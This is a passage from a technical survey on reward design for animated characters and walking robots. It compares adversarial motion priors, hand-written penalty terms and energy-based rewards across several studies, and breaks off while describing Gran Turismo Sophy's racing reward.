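| Cross an obstacle course | Running, leaping and rolling | 22 | 0.27 |
| Cross stepping stones | Jumping | 29 | 0.56 |
| | Cartwheels | 14 | 0.43 |

Swapping the clips changes the style without changing the form of the task reward, and a single 18-second recording was enough to produce a zombie that dribbles a football. The zombie's return of 0.94 for following a direction makes its style look less harmful to task performance than it is, because Peng and colleagues fixed the commanded speed at 1 metre per second for the zombie and stealthy walks. The comparison is fairer on the other tasks, where the zombie style reduced the return from 0.63 to 0.50 and from 0.78 to 0.60. Returns on different tasks are not comparable.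 For example, a character going to a location earns most of its reward near the target, so the journey lowers the return however well the character walks.

With the mixed clips, the humanoid walked when the commanded speed was about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5. The walking-only and running-only experiments tested whether the speed command alone could have produced these changes of gait, and it could not. With only walking clips, the humanoid kept walking when the command called for a run, even though a character moving at 1.5 metres per second under a command of 4.5 gets a task reward of just 0.11. The motion prior can therefore make an agent perform worse at its task when the right clips are missing.

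The policies also combined movements that no clip showed together. Some clips showed walking and others punching, and the humanoid learned to walk to a target and then punch it. After Peng and colleagues added clips of people getting up, it learned to tuck into a roll when falling forward to stand up sooner, although nobody in the clips had rolled that way. Doing two things at once was harder, as in one experiment where the humanoid had to walk in a given direction while holding a hand at a given height.

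| Clips | Return for walking | Return for the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Waving only | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Walking only | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The humanoid shuffled clumsily when trained only on waving clips, and mostly ignored the hand task when trained only on walking clips. It did fairly well when trained on both, but some movements looked unnatural, especially when it had to raise its hand high.

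Peng and colleagues also trained some policies without motion data and others with a two-level controller similar to Puppeteer. All three approaches reached comparable task returns, but the two that used clips looked far more lifelike. The two-level controller learned new tasks faster, but only after 300 million steps of preparation, and its upper network could still send the lower one unfamiliar instructions that led to odd movements. The researchers judged appearance themselves by watching videos.

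### Copying a single clip

Peng and colleagues removed the task reward and had each policy imitate one clip. They compared the results with DeepMimic, a 2018 motion-tracking method by Peng and others that uses a hand-designed reward for matching each pose. Error was the average distance between corresponding joints after aligning the motions to allow for differences in timing. AMP had the larger error on 18 of 20 motions, though many of the gaps were small, such as 3.0 centimetres against 1.8 for walking. It did better on a spin and a sideflip. On a front flip, its error was 42.5 centimetres because the character shuffled forward to avoid falling instead of flipping.

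The same tests showed that the gradient penalty and the velocity features were the parts of AMP that mattered most. Without the gradient penalty, performance swung widely during training and the final movements had visible faults. Without joint and body velocities among the features, a character that was supposed to roll tended to lie on the ground in a fixed pose. Two consecutive poses contain some velocity information, but evidently not enough for the discriminator to penalise lying still.

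### What people still choose by hand

AMP removes the hand-written style terms, but the designer still makes many choices. The chosen features determine which differences the discriminator can detect, as the failed roll shows. The designer also sets the 0.5 weights, the size of the gradient penalty and the rule for ending a trial. The discount factor differs between experiments, at 0.95 for copying a clip and 0.99 for tasks.

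The task rewards are not always simple either. The dribbling reward has four terms, weighted 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which cover the character's movement towards the ball and the ball's movement towards the target. The target-hitting reward has separate formulas for when the character is far from the target, when it is within 1.375 metres, and after the hit.

The most important choice is the set of clips, since it now defines good style. Picking clips is easier than writing formulas because a person can judge a clip by watching it. But someone still has to anticipate which speeds, turns and recoveries the agent will need.

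### Unstable training and a score without an explanation

The policy and the discriminator train together, and each changes what the other has to learn. If the discriminator gets too far ahead, nearly everything the agent does scores close to −1, and the policy gets little indication of how to improve. Even a good discriminator returns only one number, so the designer can't tell from the flailing runner's −0.8 whether the fault lies in the arms, the feet or the rhythm.

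Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior*, dealt with both problems by replacing the discriminator with a generative network that predicts the next natural pose from the current one. They trained it on about 16 minutes of human walking, which they recorded and converted to the proportions of NAVIAI, a humanoid robot 1.65 metres tall. A second network learned to steer the generator towards a commanded speed. They froze both networks while training the policy. The policy earned exp(−0.7·‖q − q_ref‖) for keeping its joint angles q close to the predicted angles q_ref, plus a similar reward for the positions of points such as the wrists and ankles. By comparing q with q_ref, a designer can see which joint is wrong and by how much.

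The team measured naturalness by the Fréchet distance between the distributions of joint angles in the robot's motion and in the converted recordings, where lower is better. The generative prior scored 0.931, compared with 2.088 for the best AMP baseline and 3.118 for the best baseline without motion data. It followed speed commands better than the AMP baselines but slightly less well than the best baseline without motion data, with a tracking reward of 2.45 against 2.59.

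The distance uses the same joint angles that the new method's reward tracks directly, so the test favours the new method over AMP. The evaluation also included no human raters. The new method keeps 13 hand-weighted reward terms, including ones for tilt, torque and the time the feet spend in the air. Without the generative prior but with everything else kept, the distance was 2.744, better than either baseline without motion data, so some of the improvement came from ordinary reward design.

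*PRIOR* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler generator with no neural network. It cuts one clean stride from the motion capture at each of several speeds, then blends the two strides nearest to the commanded speed into a reference motion. For example, with strides recorded at 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second, a command of 0.7 would blend 60 percent of the slower stride with 40 percent of the faster one. The policy earns rewards for staying close to this reference.

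In simulation, their humanoid crossed two kinds of staircase, boxes and flat ground in 100 percent of trials, both with and without the reference gaits. The average reward was about 10 percent lower without them, at 23.7 compared with 26.3. Han and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the reference gaits make movement smoother and more efficient. That is weak evidence, especially if the totals include the rewards for following the reference, which the version without it could not earn. They did not compare PRIOR with AMP, and the policy controls only the 12 leg joints, so the experiment doesn't test whether arm movement is natural. It does show that a robot can learn to cross difficult ground under a motion-based style reward without adversarial training.

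### Mode collapse

Given a large and varied set of clips, an AMP policy tends to imitate a few of the movements and ignore the rest, a problem known as mode collapse. In principle, the style reward should correct this. If an agent makes some transition ten times as often as the actors did, an ideal discriminator lowers its style reward to 0.17, while the neglected movements could earn close to 1. But the agent earns that higher reward only if it happens to try those movements, and an agent that has learned to jog would have to make many clumsy, low-scoring attempts before it could do a cartwheel. The character that shuffled instead of flipping was stuck in a similar way.

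*Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, including Peng, 2025) returns to tracking a clip frame by frame but uses a discriminator to weight the tracking errors. At each moment, the method subtracts the character's features from the reference's to get a list of errors. The discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's error lists from a single positive example, a list of zeros representing perfect tracking. As the agent gets better at some features, the discriminator gives more weight to the errors that remain, whereas DeepMimic needs a designer to fix the weights in advance. Here the gradient penalty applies to the agent's samples, because otherwise the discriminator could score everything but exact zeros as equally bad.

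The table gives the average position error in metres for a simulated humanoid.

| Motion | Seconds of data | AMP | DeepMimic | Differential discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.8 | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.165 |
| Sideflip | 2.4 | 0.387 | 0.138 | 0.145 |
| Backflip | 1.8 | 0.267 | 0.111 | 0.062 |
| Parkour vault | 5.2 | 0.214 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| Dance collection | 2,804 | 0.299 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
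| Mixed movement collection | 5,470 | 0.438 | 0.029 | 0.028 |

On the two large collections, the new method matched DeepMimic without hand-set weights, and it succeeded on the vault, where DeepMimic's character tripped and then ran in place. AMP's movement may have been better than its errors suggest, because nothing keeps an AMP policy in sync with the clip and this error measure, unlike the one in the 2021 comparison, doesn't allow for differences in timing.

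The remedy also fails on some motions. On the sideflip, the character learned to stand without completing the flip. On the run, it kept drifting from the right position, probably because position makes up only three of the discriminator's many inputs and the gradient penalty keeps the discriminator from weighting them much more than the rest. A policy that tracks a clip also needs a target pose at every moment, so it loses AMP's freedom to choose and combine movements.

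The team also tried the discriminator without any motion data, on a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They supplied target values for 12 objectives from a widely used hand-tuned walking reward and let the discriminator balance them. The hand-tuned reward produced small, jittery steps. With the discriminator, the robot lifted its feet higher and took longer strides, but it followed speed commands slightly less well. Only the researchers judged the gaits, but the result suggests that some unnatural walking comes from badly balanced reward terms rather than missing ones.

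### Terrain, and motions a robot cannot perform

Researchers soon applied AMP to robots, including a real four-legged one, where a mismatch between the clips and the body matters more than it does for animated characters. Converting a person's movement to a robot's joints can produce feet that float above the ground or a torso that leans too far to balance. A discriminator trained on such clips rewards the robot for copying these faults, which it cannot do safely. If the clips were all recorded on a flat studio floor, the discriminator also scores any adjustment to stairs or a narrow beam as unnatural.

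In *T-GMP*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) address both for Kuavo, a full-size humanoid. They built each kind of terrain in a motion-capture studio, recorded people crossing it and adapted the recorded motions to the robot. Then they used AMP to train a separate expert policy for each terrain in simulation and recorded the experts. Since the simulated robot has to obey physics, these new recordings contain only movements it can perform. The final dataset has about 29.6 minutes of motion over eight terrains, with a height map of the ground attached to every pose. A generative network trained on this data supplies the examples. The discriminator receives the height map along with each transition, so it can score outstretched arms as natural on a beam but unnatural on a flat floor.

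The table shows the percentage of successful crossings in simulation on three of the seven terrains.

| Method | Beam | Gap | Stairs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without motion data | 79.7 | 93.0 | 85.6 |
| AMP | 86.7 | 93.0 | 82.6 |
| T-GMP | 96.9 | 98.8 | 93.8 |
| T-GMP, discriminator without height map | 81.4 | 96.9 | 82.4 |
| T-GMP without foothold penalty | 94.1 | 98.1 | 85.9 |

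In stair descent, AMP did worse than training without motion data, as one would expect if a fixed standard of natural movement discourages the adjustments that stairs require. T-GMP's joint movements were also closer on average to the human recordings than AMP's.

But T-GMP also relies on hand-written rewards. Its foothold penalty is a hand-written formula that penalizes toes too close to a step and soles that hang over an edge, and without it T-GMP loses most of its advantage on descending stairs. Guo and colleagues also gave the experts for terrains such as stairs and beams hand-written constraints on body height and arm position. The spread arms on the beam therefore come partly from the people recorded in the studio and partly from a designer who already knew that spread arms help. The method cannot use most public motion collections because they lack matching terrain data.

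### Pushes

Clips of normal walking do not cover the states a robot enters after a hard shove, so they do not show how to recover from one. AMP's features also describe the robot's pose but not the forces and momentum that determine whether it will fall. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps AMP's least-squares loss and reward formula but gives the discriminator eight consecutive steps of data on the movement of the centre of mass, the body's angular momentum, the forces under the feet and which feet are touching the ground. The reference data come from an optimiser rather than from a person or animal. The optimiser plans walking and running for a simplified robot, a single rigid body with two points of contact.

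In simulation they pushed a Unitree G1 humanoid from four directions, each time changing its speed by 3 metres per second at a stroke.

| Training | Trials without a fall (%) | Average recovery time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 5.5 | 10.52 |
| Fixed formula for matching the same data | 14.1 | 9.73 |
| AMP | 73.4 | 4.76 |
| Adversarial dynamics prior | 91.4 | 2.48 |

The recovery times count each fall as a fixed long time, so they partly repeat the first column. The fixed formula used the same features and reference data as the adversarial prior, and rewarded the robot for staying close to the average of each type of movement. It scored 14.1 percent, far below the adversarial method, although a better formula might have narrowed the gap. The adversarial method was also sensitive to design choices. Its success rate fell to 49.2 percent with four steps of data instead of eight,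 and to 33.6 percent with sixteen.

The AMP policy in this comparison learned from the same computed movements, which Lee and colleagues had converted to joint angles. A version trained on good motion capture might have done better. Their method does not directly enforce natural joint movement, which was part of AMP's purpose, and they propose combining it with a prior based on poses.

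## Walking robots trained on written penalties, motion data or a few simple terms

Unlike an animated character, a robot that moves badly can burn out its motors, so designers add long lists of penalties to its reward for safety as well as looks. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a few seconds of animal motion data could replace such a list on a real four-legged robot.

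### One robot and three rewards

The robot was a Unitree A1, which has 12 motors and weighs about 12 kilograms. It had to follow commands for forward speed (from −1 to 2 metres per second), sideways speed and turning rate. The task reward was

w₁·exp(−‖c − v‖) + w₂·exp(−|k − ω|)

where c and v are the commanded and actual velocities along the ground, and k and ω are the commanded and actual turning rates. The team trained one policy on this reward alone and another with 13 written style terms added. The third policy had an adversarial motion prior instead, with the same discriminator loss and reward formula as the animated characters. The style reward had a weight of 0.65 and the task reward 0.35.

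The motion data totalled 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot, which the team converted to the robot's proportions. The AMP policy was then trained for 4 billion steps, about four years of simulated time, which took 16 hours on one graphics processor. To prepare the policy for a real robot, the simulator varied the friction, body mass and motor response, and jolted the robot at random.

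### The 13 written terms

The written reward came from an earlier paper, *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues simulated thousands of robots at once and taught a different four-legged robot, ANYmal, to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. They describe nine reward terms, including those for following commands. Escontrela and colleagues list a version with 15 terms, two for following commands and 13 for style.

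| Kind of term | What it measures | Fault it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Body movement (3 terms) | Vertical speed, rolling and pitching, tilt | Bouncing, rocking and leaning |
| Effort and smoothness (3) | Torque, joint acceleration, changes in the motor commands | Violent or jittery movement |
| Hardware limits (3) | Joint angles below or above their range, excess torque | Forcing a joint against its stop, demanding more than a motor can give |
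| Contact (2) | Contact by parts other than the feet, large contact forces | Walking on the knees, knocking the legs, stamping |
| Falling (1) | Whether the trial has ended early | Falling over |
| Step length (1) | Time each foot spends in the air | Short, shuffling steps |

Rudin and colleagues say they penalise torque, acceleration, command changes and collisions to get "smoother, more natural motion", and reward long steps because the result is "more visually appealing". The purpose of the other terms is fairly clear from their formulas.

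The weights are harder to justify, because designers have no theory for choosing them and find them by trial and error. They range from 10 for moving a joint past its limit to 0.00000025 for joint acceleration, partly because the terms have different units.

### Results at four speeds

Escontrela and colleagues measured how well each policy kept to the commanded speed and how much energy it used. Their energy measure, the cost of transport, is

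power ÷ (weight × speed)

Cost of transport has no units, so it can be used to compare robots of different sizes. A cost of 1 means that moving one metre forward takes as much energy as lifting the robot one metre. The power here is each joint's torque multiplied by its speed, counted only when the motor is driving the movement and not braking it. It leaves out heat lost in the motors and the electronics.

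| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed, task reward only | Speed, written style | Speed, AMP | Cost, task reward only | Cost, written style | Cost, AMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 14.03 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 8.00 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 6.05 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.52 | 5.18 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

The policy trained without a style reward moved the robot by vibrating its legs violently against the ground, exploiting errors in the simulator's approximation of foot contact. Its cost of transport of 14.03 at 0.42 metres per second means about 690 watts of mechanical power for a 12-kilogram robot, compared with about 45 for the AMP policy at the same command. The team never ran the vibrating policy on the real robot because it would probably have damaged it. Yet it followed the commanded speed most closely of the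 three policies, so it was the best by the task reward.

Either style reward removed the vibration. The written terms reduced the cost of transport by 73 to 89 percent, depending on speed, and with AMP it was a further 21 to 32 percent lower. Most of the reduction therefore came from having some style reward, and a smaller part came from learning that reward from a dog's motion data.

The AMP policy was always too slow, by 0.03 to 0.09 metres per second, while the policy with written terms was always too fast, by 0.01 to 0.08. The average error was 0.06 for both, so the AMP policy's slowness is not evidence that written terms give better speed control. The policy with no style reward was more accurate than either, with an error of about 0.02.

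The AMP policy also changed gait with speed. It paced at 1 metre per second and switched to a canter, which includes a moment with all four feet off the ground, when the commanded speed jumped to 2. In another test it trotted at 1.7. The dog had used all these gaits, but the policy learned when to use each one. On the real robot, it followed a route with sharp turns, although the clips did not show the dog moving at the required speeds.

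### What the comparison leaves open

Escontrela and colleagues call the AMP movement naturalistic and support this with video frames and diagrams of when each foot touched the ground, but they did not ask anyone to rate the gaits. The difference between 1.4 and 1.0 in cost of transport does not show which gait an observer would find more natural.

They explain the saving by saying that evolution made dogs efficient and the policy learned this from the clips. That is plausible, since the AMP reward contains no energy term. But the discriminator also gives low scores to any jerky movement, and avoiding such movement would save energy even if the dog were inefficient. Training on clips of a lame or exhausted dog would help separate the two explanations.

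The comparison also uses one hand-written reward to represent all of them, and that reward was a weak baseline for energy use. It has no energy term, and its torque penalty is tiny. If the 12 torques averaged 10 newton-metres, the penalty as listed would subtract about 0.0003 from a reward whose two tracking terms can add up to 1.5.

Later work on the Unitree G1 humanoid, *RuN* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), did compare the robot's movements with human data. It used a Fréchet distance like the one in Zhang and colleagues' study of NAVIAI, where lower values are closer to human. Humanoid-Gym, an existing written reward, scored 3.87, AMP scored 2.82 and RuN scored 0.88. RuN uses a frozen network to propose a human-like pose for the commanded speed, and a trained policy that adds corrections to keep the robot balanced. The written reward had the smallest speed error, at 0.273 metres per second,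 but RuN (0.287) and AMP (0.290) were close.

Li and colleagues also trained their system without the pose network, and it scored 2.66, slightly better than AMP. They describe this version as using the full reward but no reference motion, so it is unclear what happened to the terms for matching the reference. If the policy learned mainly from the task terms and the 12 written regularisation terms, then the gap between the two written rewards was larger than the gap between the weaker one and AMP. Comparing against a single written baseline cannot show how good written rewards can be.

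In *Predictive Style Matching*, Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 with a written reward for following commands and penalties for faults such as leaning, slipping feet, jerky commands and hard impacts. None of the terms specified how the arms should move. They then added targets from a network trained on human walking. The network uses the legs' recent movement to predict the angles of 17 upper-body joints and eight features of the gait, such as step length. Training rewards the robot for matching these predictions, and the robot doesn't need the network afterwards.

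The average distance from human upper-body motion was 2.41 with the written reward and 0.31 with the added targets. For gait features, the distance was 0.81 with the written reward and 0.21 with the added targets. Speed tracking was about the same in both cases. The gap was widest for the upper body, where the written reward gave the least guidance. These distances again measure resemblance to recordings, and no observers rated the movement.

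The same study suggests that copying people too closely can make a robot less stable. A third policy, which tracked recorded clips pose by pose, moved most like a person but failed to recover from disturbances about five times as often as the policy with predicted targets. The reward for matching the clip discourages the unusual movements that regain balance. The written reward doesn't, and the policy trained on it fell about as rarely as the one with predicted targets.

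### A humanoid trained in 15 minutes

Besides being robust, written rewards need no recordings and no conversion of motion from one body to another, and a designer can read a term and see what it does. The usual objection is that the list of terms becomes unmanageable, reaching 20 or more for a humanoid. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) kept the list to fewer than ten by adding a term only when training failed without it.

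Their reward increases when the robot follows the commanded speed and turning rate, lifts its feet to a suitable height and stays up. It penalises a leaning torso, joint angles far from a default pose, feet that cross or point in different directions, and abrupt changes in the motor commands. The penalties start small and increase as the robot learns to stay up longer. With much the same reward, a G1 and a Booster T1 learned to walk over rough ground and withstand pushes after 15 minutes of training on one graphics card.

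The speed comes largely from the learning algorithms, which reuse old experience that the standard method discards. The shorter reward helps with tuning, because a designer with eight weights to adjust can try many more combinations than one with 25. But the team did not compare its reward with a longer one under the same algorithm, so the study shows that a short reward can work, but not whether it works better than a long one.

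Seo and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as natural, but for their walking experiments they report only the reward for following the commanded speed, with no ratings or comparison with human data. The short reward also contains a good deal of hand-written style, since the designer chooses a default pose that sets how a standing robot should hold its arms and bend its knees. The training procedure adds more by using mirror-image copies of the robot's experience to encourage symmetrical walking.

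### Arm swing without an arm term

A robot can also learn a natural movement that no reward term describes. In *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained a controller for Digit, a 1.6-metre humanoid, entirely in simulation. The robot then walked outdoors on pavements, grass and running tracks through a week of full-day tests without falling. When its left leg lifted, its right arm swung forward, as a person's does, although the reward had no term for arm swing and training used no recordings of people.

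The arm swing likely emerged because it saves energy. Radosavovic and colleagues cite research on people suggesting that swinging the arms takes little effort and reduces the energy needed to walk. Their reward included energy terms, so a policy that swung the arms could score higher. They offer this explanation only as a possibility, and they did not report training a policy without the energy terms to see whether the swing disappeared.

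The reward also drew on knowledge of human walking, which its designers took from biomechanics. They tuned the reward by trial and error, including its gait parameters, until they were satisfied. Here too, they showed naturalness in photographs and video but did not measure it. They report one visible flaw, a slight asymmetry that made the robot better at stepping to the left than to the right.

Leaving the arms out of a reward does not reliably produce an arm swing. The written reward that Nedelchev and colleagues used had no arm terms, and the robot's upper-body motion was far from human. The Digit result shows that an arm term isn't always necessary, but leaving it out can matter a great deal, as it did on the G1. The robots and rewards differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

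### Gaits that come from saving energy

Horses walk, trot and gallop at different speeds partly because each gait is the cheapest at its own speed. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tried to reproduce this on the A1, the robot that Escontrela and colleagues later used. For a target speed c, the reward was

r = 20c − 20·|c − v| − y² − w² − 0.04·P

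where v is the forward speed, y the sideways speed, w the turning rate and P the total mechanical power of the motors. The first term is a bonus for not falling. It exactly cancels the speed penalty for standing still, so a motionless robot earns about zero, while one that moves at the target speed earns 20c minus the cost of its energy.

The energy term is a significant part of this reward. Assuming the paper measures energy in joules, its figures imply that the robot used about 40 watts at a target speed of 0.9 metres per second, which subtracts 1.6 from a maximum reward of 18 per step.

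The team trained a separate policy for each of three speeds, using the same weights.

| Target speed (m/s) | Gait that appeared | Energy per metre | Energy per metre, controller with the gait prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walk, one foot at a time | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The reward has no terms for feet or gaits. The same sequences of footfalls appeared on the real robot, and its steps became irregular on rocks or loose planks, as animals' steps do. When the team removed the energy term, every policy tapped its feet rapidly, much as the A1 vibrated when it had only a task reward. The single energy penalty also reduced torque, foot slip, joint speed and abrupt commands, which other designers penalise separately.

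This is the strongest evidence in favour of simple written rewards. Dividing the energy figures by the robot's weight gives costs of transport of about 0.26, 0.35 and 0.77, while the lowest that Escontrela and colleagues obtained with AMP was 0.93. The two studies used different simulators and ground, and Fu and colleagues let braking power offset driving power, which lowers their figures. Even so, a written reward with a proper energy term would have been a much stronger baseline for AMP.

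The evidence that the gaits resemble those of animals is weaker. Fu and colleagues compared Froude numbers, v²/(g·h), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. Animals of different sizes tend to change gait at similar Froude numbers. The robot's values were 0.06, 0.32 and 1.11, close to the 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 at which sheep change gait. This match does not show how the legs moved, because the formula depends only on speed and hip height, and the team had chosen the speeds. The robot did walk and trot at speeds where a sheep would do the same, which does count as evidence.

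The fast gait matches less well. A galloping animal sets its feet down one after another, but the robot galloped for only a few seconds before settling into a bounce in which all four feet landed at about the same time. The comparison puts this bounce in the same category as a canter or gallop, although few people would expect a sheep to run that way. Nobody rated any of the gaits, and the team did not compare joint movements with recordings of animals.

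The energy term also depended on gently uneven training terrain. When the team made the ground perfectly flat, all ten training runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. Uneven ground forces a robot to lift its feet and keep its balance, which designers otherwise have to reward explicitly. A single policy trained for all speeds learned only to walk and trot, and it kept trotting at high speed, where that wasted energy. A new policy learned to change gait smoothly only after the team had it imitate the three separate policies.

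### Effort and pain in simulated muscles

Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, did measure the result against human data. They trained four simulated people with between 18 and 90 muscles, using the same reward for each:

r = speed reward − effort − pain

The speed reward rises until the model reaches 1.2 metres per second, a typical walking speed, and then stays constant. The effort term combines muscle activity, abrupt changes in the signals to the muscles, and the number of muscles active at once. The pain term penalises forcing a joint past its limit and landing with more than 1.2 times the body's weight on a foot.

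The pain terms were necessary because a model penalized only for effort can find an unnatural solution, such as locking its knee backwards and resting on the joint's limit. This keeps the leg straight with hardly any muscle activity. Giving the effort penalty a large weight at the start taught the models to do nothing, so the training procedure raised the weight only while the model was walking well and reduced it when walking got worse.

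The measure of naturalness was the share of the stride during which the average hip, knee and ankle angles stayed within one standard deviation of human data.

| Model | Muscles | Share of stride within the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in a vertical plane only | 18 | 0.67 |
| Three-dimensional | 22 | 0.73 |
| Three-dimensional, flexible trunk | 90 | 0.50 |
| Three-dimensional, jointed toes | 80 | 0.43 |

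The measure is strict, since a gait of the right shape scores badly if its angles are slightly offset. Still, the more detailed bodies walked less like people, and the one with 80 muscles swayed from side to side. The published scores are also favourable, because Schumacher and colleagues reported the most human-like policy from ten training runs. No model imitated recordings of people, but the researchers chose the weights on effort and pain by checking which values brought the gait closest to human data.

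### When efficiency can stand in for naturalness

Both the sheep-like trot and the human-like stride depend on the way of moving that takes the least effort also being the expected one. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) came close to separating the two on a G1. All its policies had the same written reward, including an effort penalty. Some also trained at first under gravity tilted by up to five degrees, as if walking downhill, with a temporary penalty on motor work. This was meant to help them find an energy-efficient gait early and keep it after the tilt was removed. Some policies had an AMP reward based on 127 clips of human walking, with a weight of only 0.1.

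| Training | Cost of transport at matched speeds | Speed error (m/s) | Trials in which the robot got stuck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward | 0.564 | 0.110 | 0.02 |
| With efficiency guidance | 0.543 | 0.118 | 0.07 |
| With AMP | 0.498 | 0.256 | 15.95 |
| With both | 0.459 | 0.244 | 4.60 |

The energy figures come from simulated forward walking and, unlike Escontrela and colleagues' figures, include braking work. The efficiency guidance reduced the energy use of AMP's gait by about 8 percent, but on the real robot Choi and colleagues could hardly tell by eye whether a policy had received it. They could easily tell whether a policy had received AMP. The robot walked with bent knees without AMP, but stood more upright and swung its arms more naturally with it. Only the researchers judged the gaits, but the result fits the idea that saving energy and looking natural are partly separate.

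AMP had greater drawbacks here than on the A1. Its speed error was more than twice that of the written reward, and the robot got stuck in about one trial in six, with large differences between training runs. Choi and colleagues attribute this to slow acceleration towards the commanded speed. A designer who needs a robot to respond promptly could reasonably choose the written reward and accept the bent knees.

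A robot's most energy-efficient gait may differ from a person's because their bodies differ. Human tendons store energy and return it at the ankle, which supplies 40 to 50 percent of the leg joints' driving work in walking. In the G1, the ankle supplied about 5 percent without AMP and 11 percent with it. Because the robot has motors where a person has tendons, it can copy the joint angles of a human stride without matching its energy efficiency. Minimising the robot's energy use does not reproduce the human stride either. Simulated muscles avoid part of this problem by giving the model a more human-like body.

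Efficiency also works as a substitute only when something else rules out gaits that use little energy but look odd. Uneven ground did this for Fu and colleagues, and pain did it for Schumacher and colleagues. In one experiment by Choi and colleagues that used tilted gravity and a penalty on motor work but no bonus for moving at a reasonable speed, the robot sometimes learned to move forward on one leg. Designers had to supply each of these safeguards from their knowledge of normal walking, though this required far less than a full description of a gait.

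A penalty can make a movement look natural only if it affects the parts that people notice. Leg movements use most of the energy in walking, so an energy term affects footfalls far more than head tilt or hand position.

### Movements that efficiency cannot define

Some movements should use more energy than the task requires. *EMoG* (2026), a system for emotion-modulated gait generation, gives a humanoid different walks for different emotions. A dejected walk and a cheerful one may cover the same ground at the same speed. An energy penalty would pull both towards the same gait, even when the robot should look cheerful and doing so takes more energy.

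Creeping has a purpose, so a designer could express part of it by penalising the force or noise of each footfall. An efficiency term, however, would discourage the deep crouch and slow, high steps. A noise penalty might produce silent walking, but not necessarily creeping that an audience would recognise. Peng and colleagues obtained recognisable creeping from 137 seconds of clips.

A designer who wants a walker to move like an old person could use a model with weak muscles and stiff joints. Minimising effort might then produce some of an old person's short steps, because the model would have the physical limits that cause them. A strong robot or a standard animated character has no such limits, so minimising its effort would remove the short steps. Even the weak model would lack the caution of someone who is afraid of falling, unless the designer added a term for it.

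An inefficient movement can still be easy to specify. In *FORGE*, Ghansah, An and colleagues (2026) got a G1 to hop on one leg and to run at up to 2.8 metres per second without human recordings. They generated movements for the robot to follow using a simplified physics model with a clock that sets when each foot may touch the ground. This approach suits hopping, which is defined by its timing, but not dancing. When Seo and colleagues wanted a G1 to dance, they set aside their short walking reward and trained the robot to track a recording of a person.

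## Gran Turismo Sophy and the rules of sportsmanship

A designer who wants a robot to walk more naturally can often penalise energy use, but no physical quantity measures whether a racing driver is fair. Sony AI faced this problem with Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent built to beat the best human players of the PlayStation game *Gran Turismo Sport*. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how they trained the agent with a hand-written reward and no demonstrations. The agent had to win races while respecting an etiquette that nobody has defined precisely.

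### Eight reward terms

Ten times a second, Sophy receives the positions, velocities and accelerations of nearby cars and a map of roughly the next six seconds of track. It then sets the steering and either the throttle or the brake. Its reward is a weighted sum of up to eight terms, with separate weights for each of three tracks.

| Term | Value at each step, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre of the track, or zero while off course |
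| Off course | −(time off course) × speed² |
| Wall | −(time touching a wall) × speed² |
| Loss of grip | Minus the amount of slip × the angle of slip, summed over the four tyres |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, negative if the opponent gains |
| Any collision | −1 if the car touches another |
| Rear-end collision | −(difference in velocity)² for a car hit from behind |
| Unsporting collision | −1 if the contact meets a written test of unfair driving |

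An agent trained with only the progress term learned to drive fast but not to race. It followed quick opponents because it could collect plenty of reward without risking a crash. The passing term applies to opponents up to 40 metres ahead and 20 metres behind. Closing a gap from 10 metres to 9 earns 1 before weighting, and losing that metre again subtracts 1, so the agent can't gain reward by passing the same car repeatedly. In one test, a team of agents averaged 19.7 points a race with the passing term and 14.9 without it.

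The off-course penalty discourages cutting corners. It grows with the square of speed, so a shortcut at 200 kilometres per hour is penalized four times as heavily as one of the same duration at 100. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300, this made the penalty so large that the team used plain speed instead and doubled the penalty at two difficult sets of bends. The team also left out the grip term there. The off-course penalty helped with speed as well as fairness, since agents trained without it drove slower laps.

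None of the terms covers blocking. The passing term even encourages defensive driving, since the agent loses reward when a car behind it gains ground. Only the collision penalties discourage the agent from defending its position unfairly, and they apply only when cars touch.

### Contact without fault

In Gran Turismo competitions, as in real motor racing, officials called stewards review incidents and decide whom to penalise. A penalised car must slow to 100 kilometres per hour in certain parts of the track. Stewards accept a small amount of accidental contact, and they consider the context, including what happens to the cars right after.

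The game gives the agent a flag when its car touches another, but the flag does not indicate who was at fault. Both cars get the same flag whether the leading driver braked early for a corner and the car behind ran into it, or the following driver rammed the leader on purpose.

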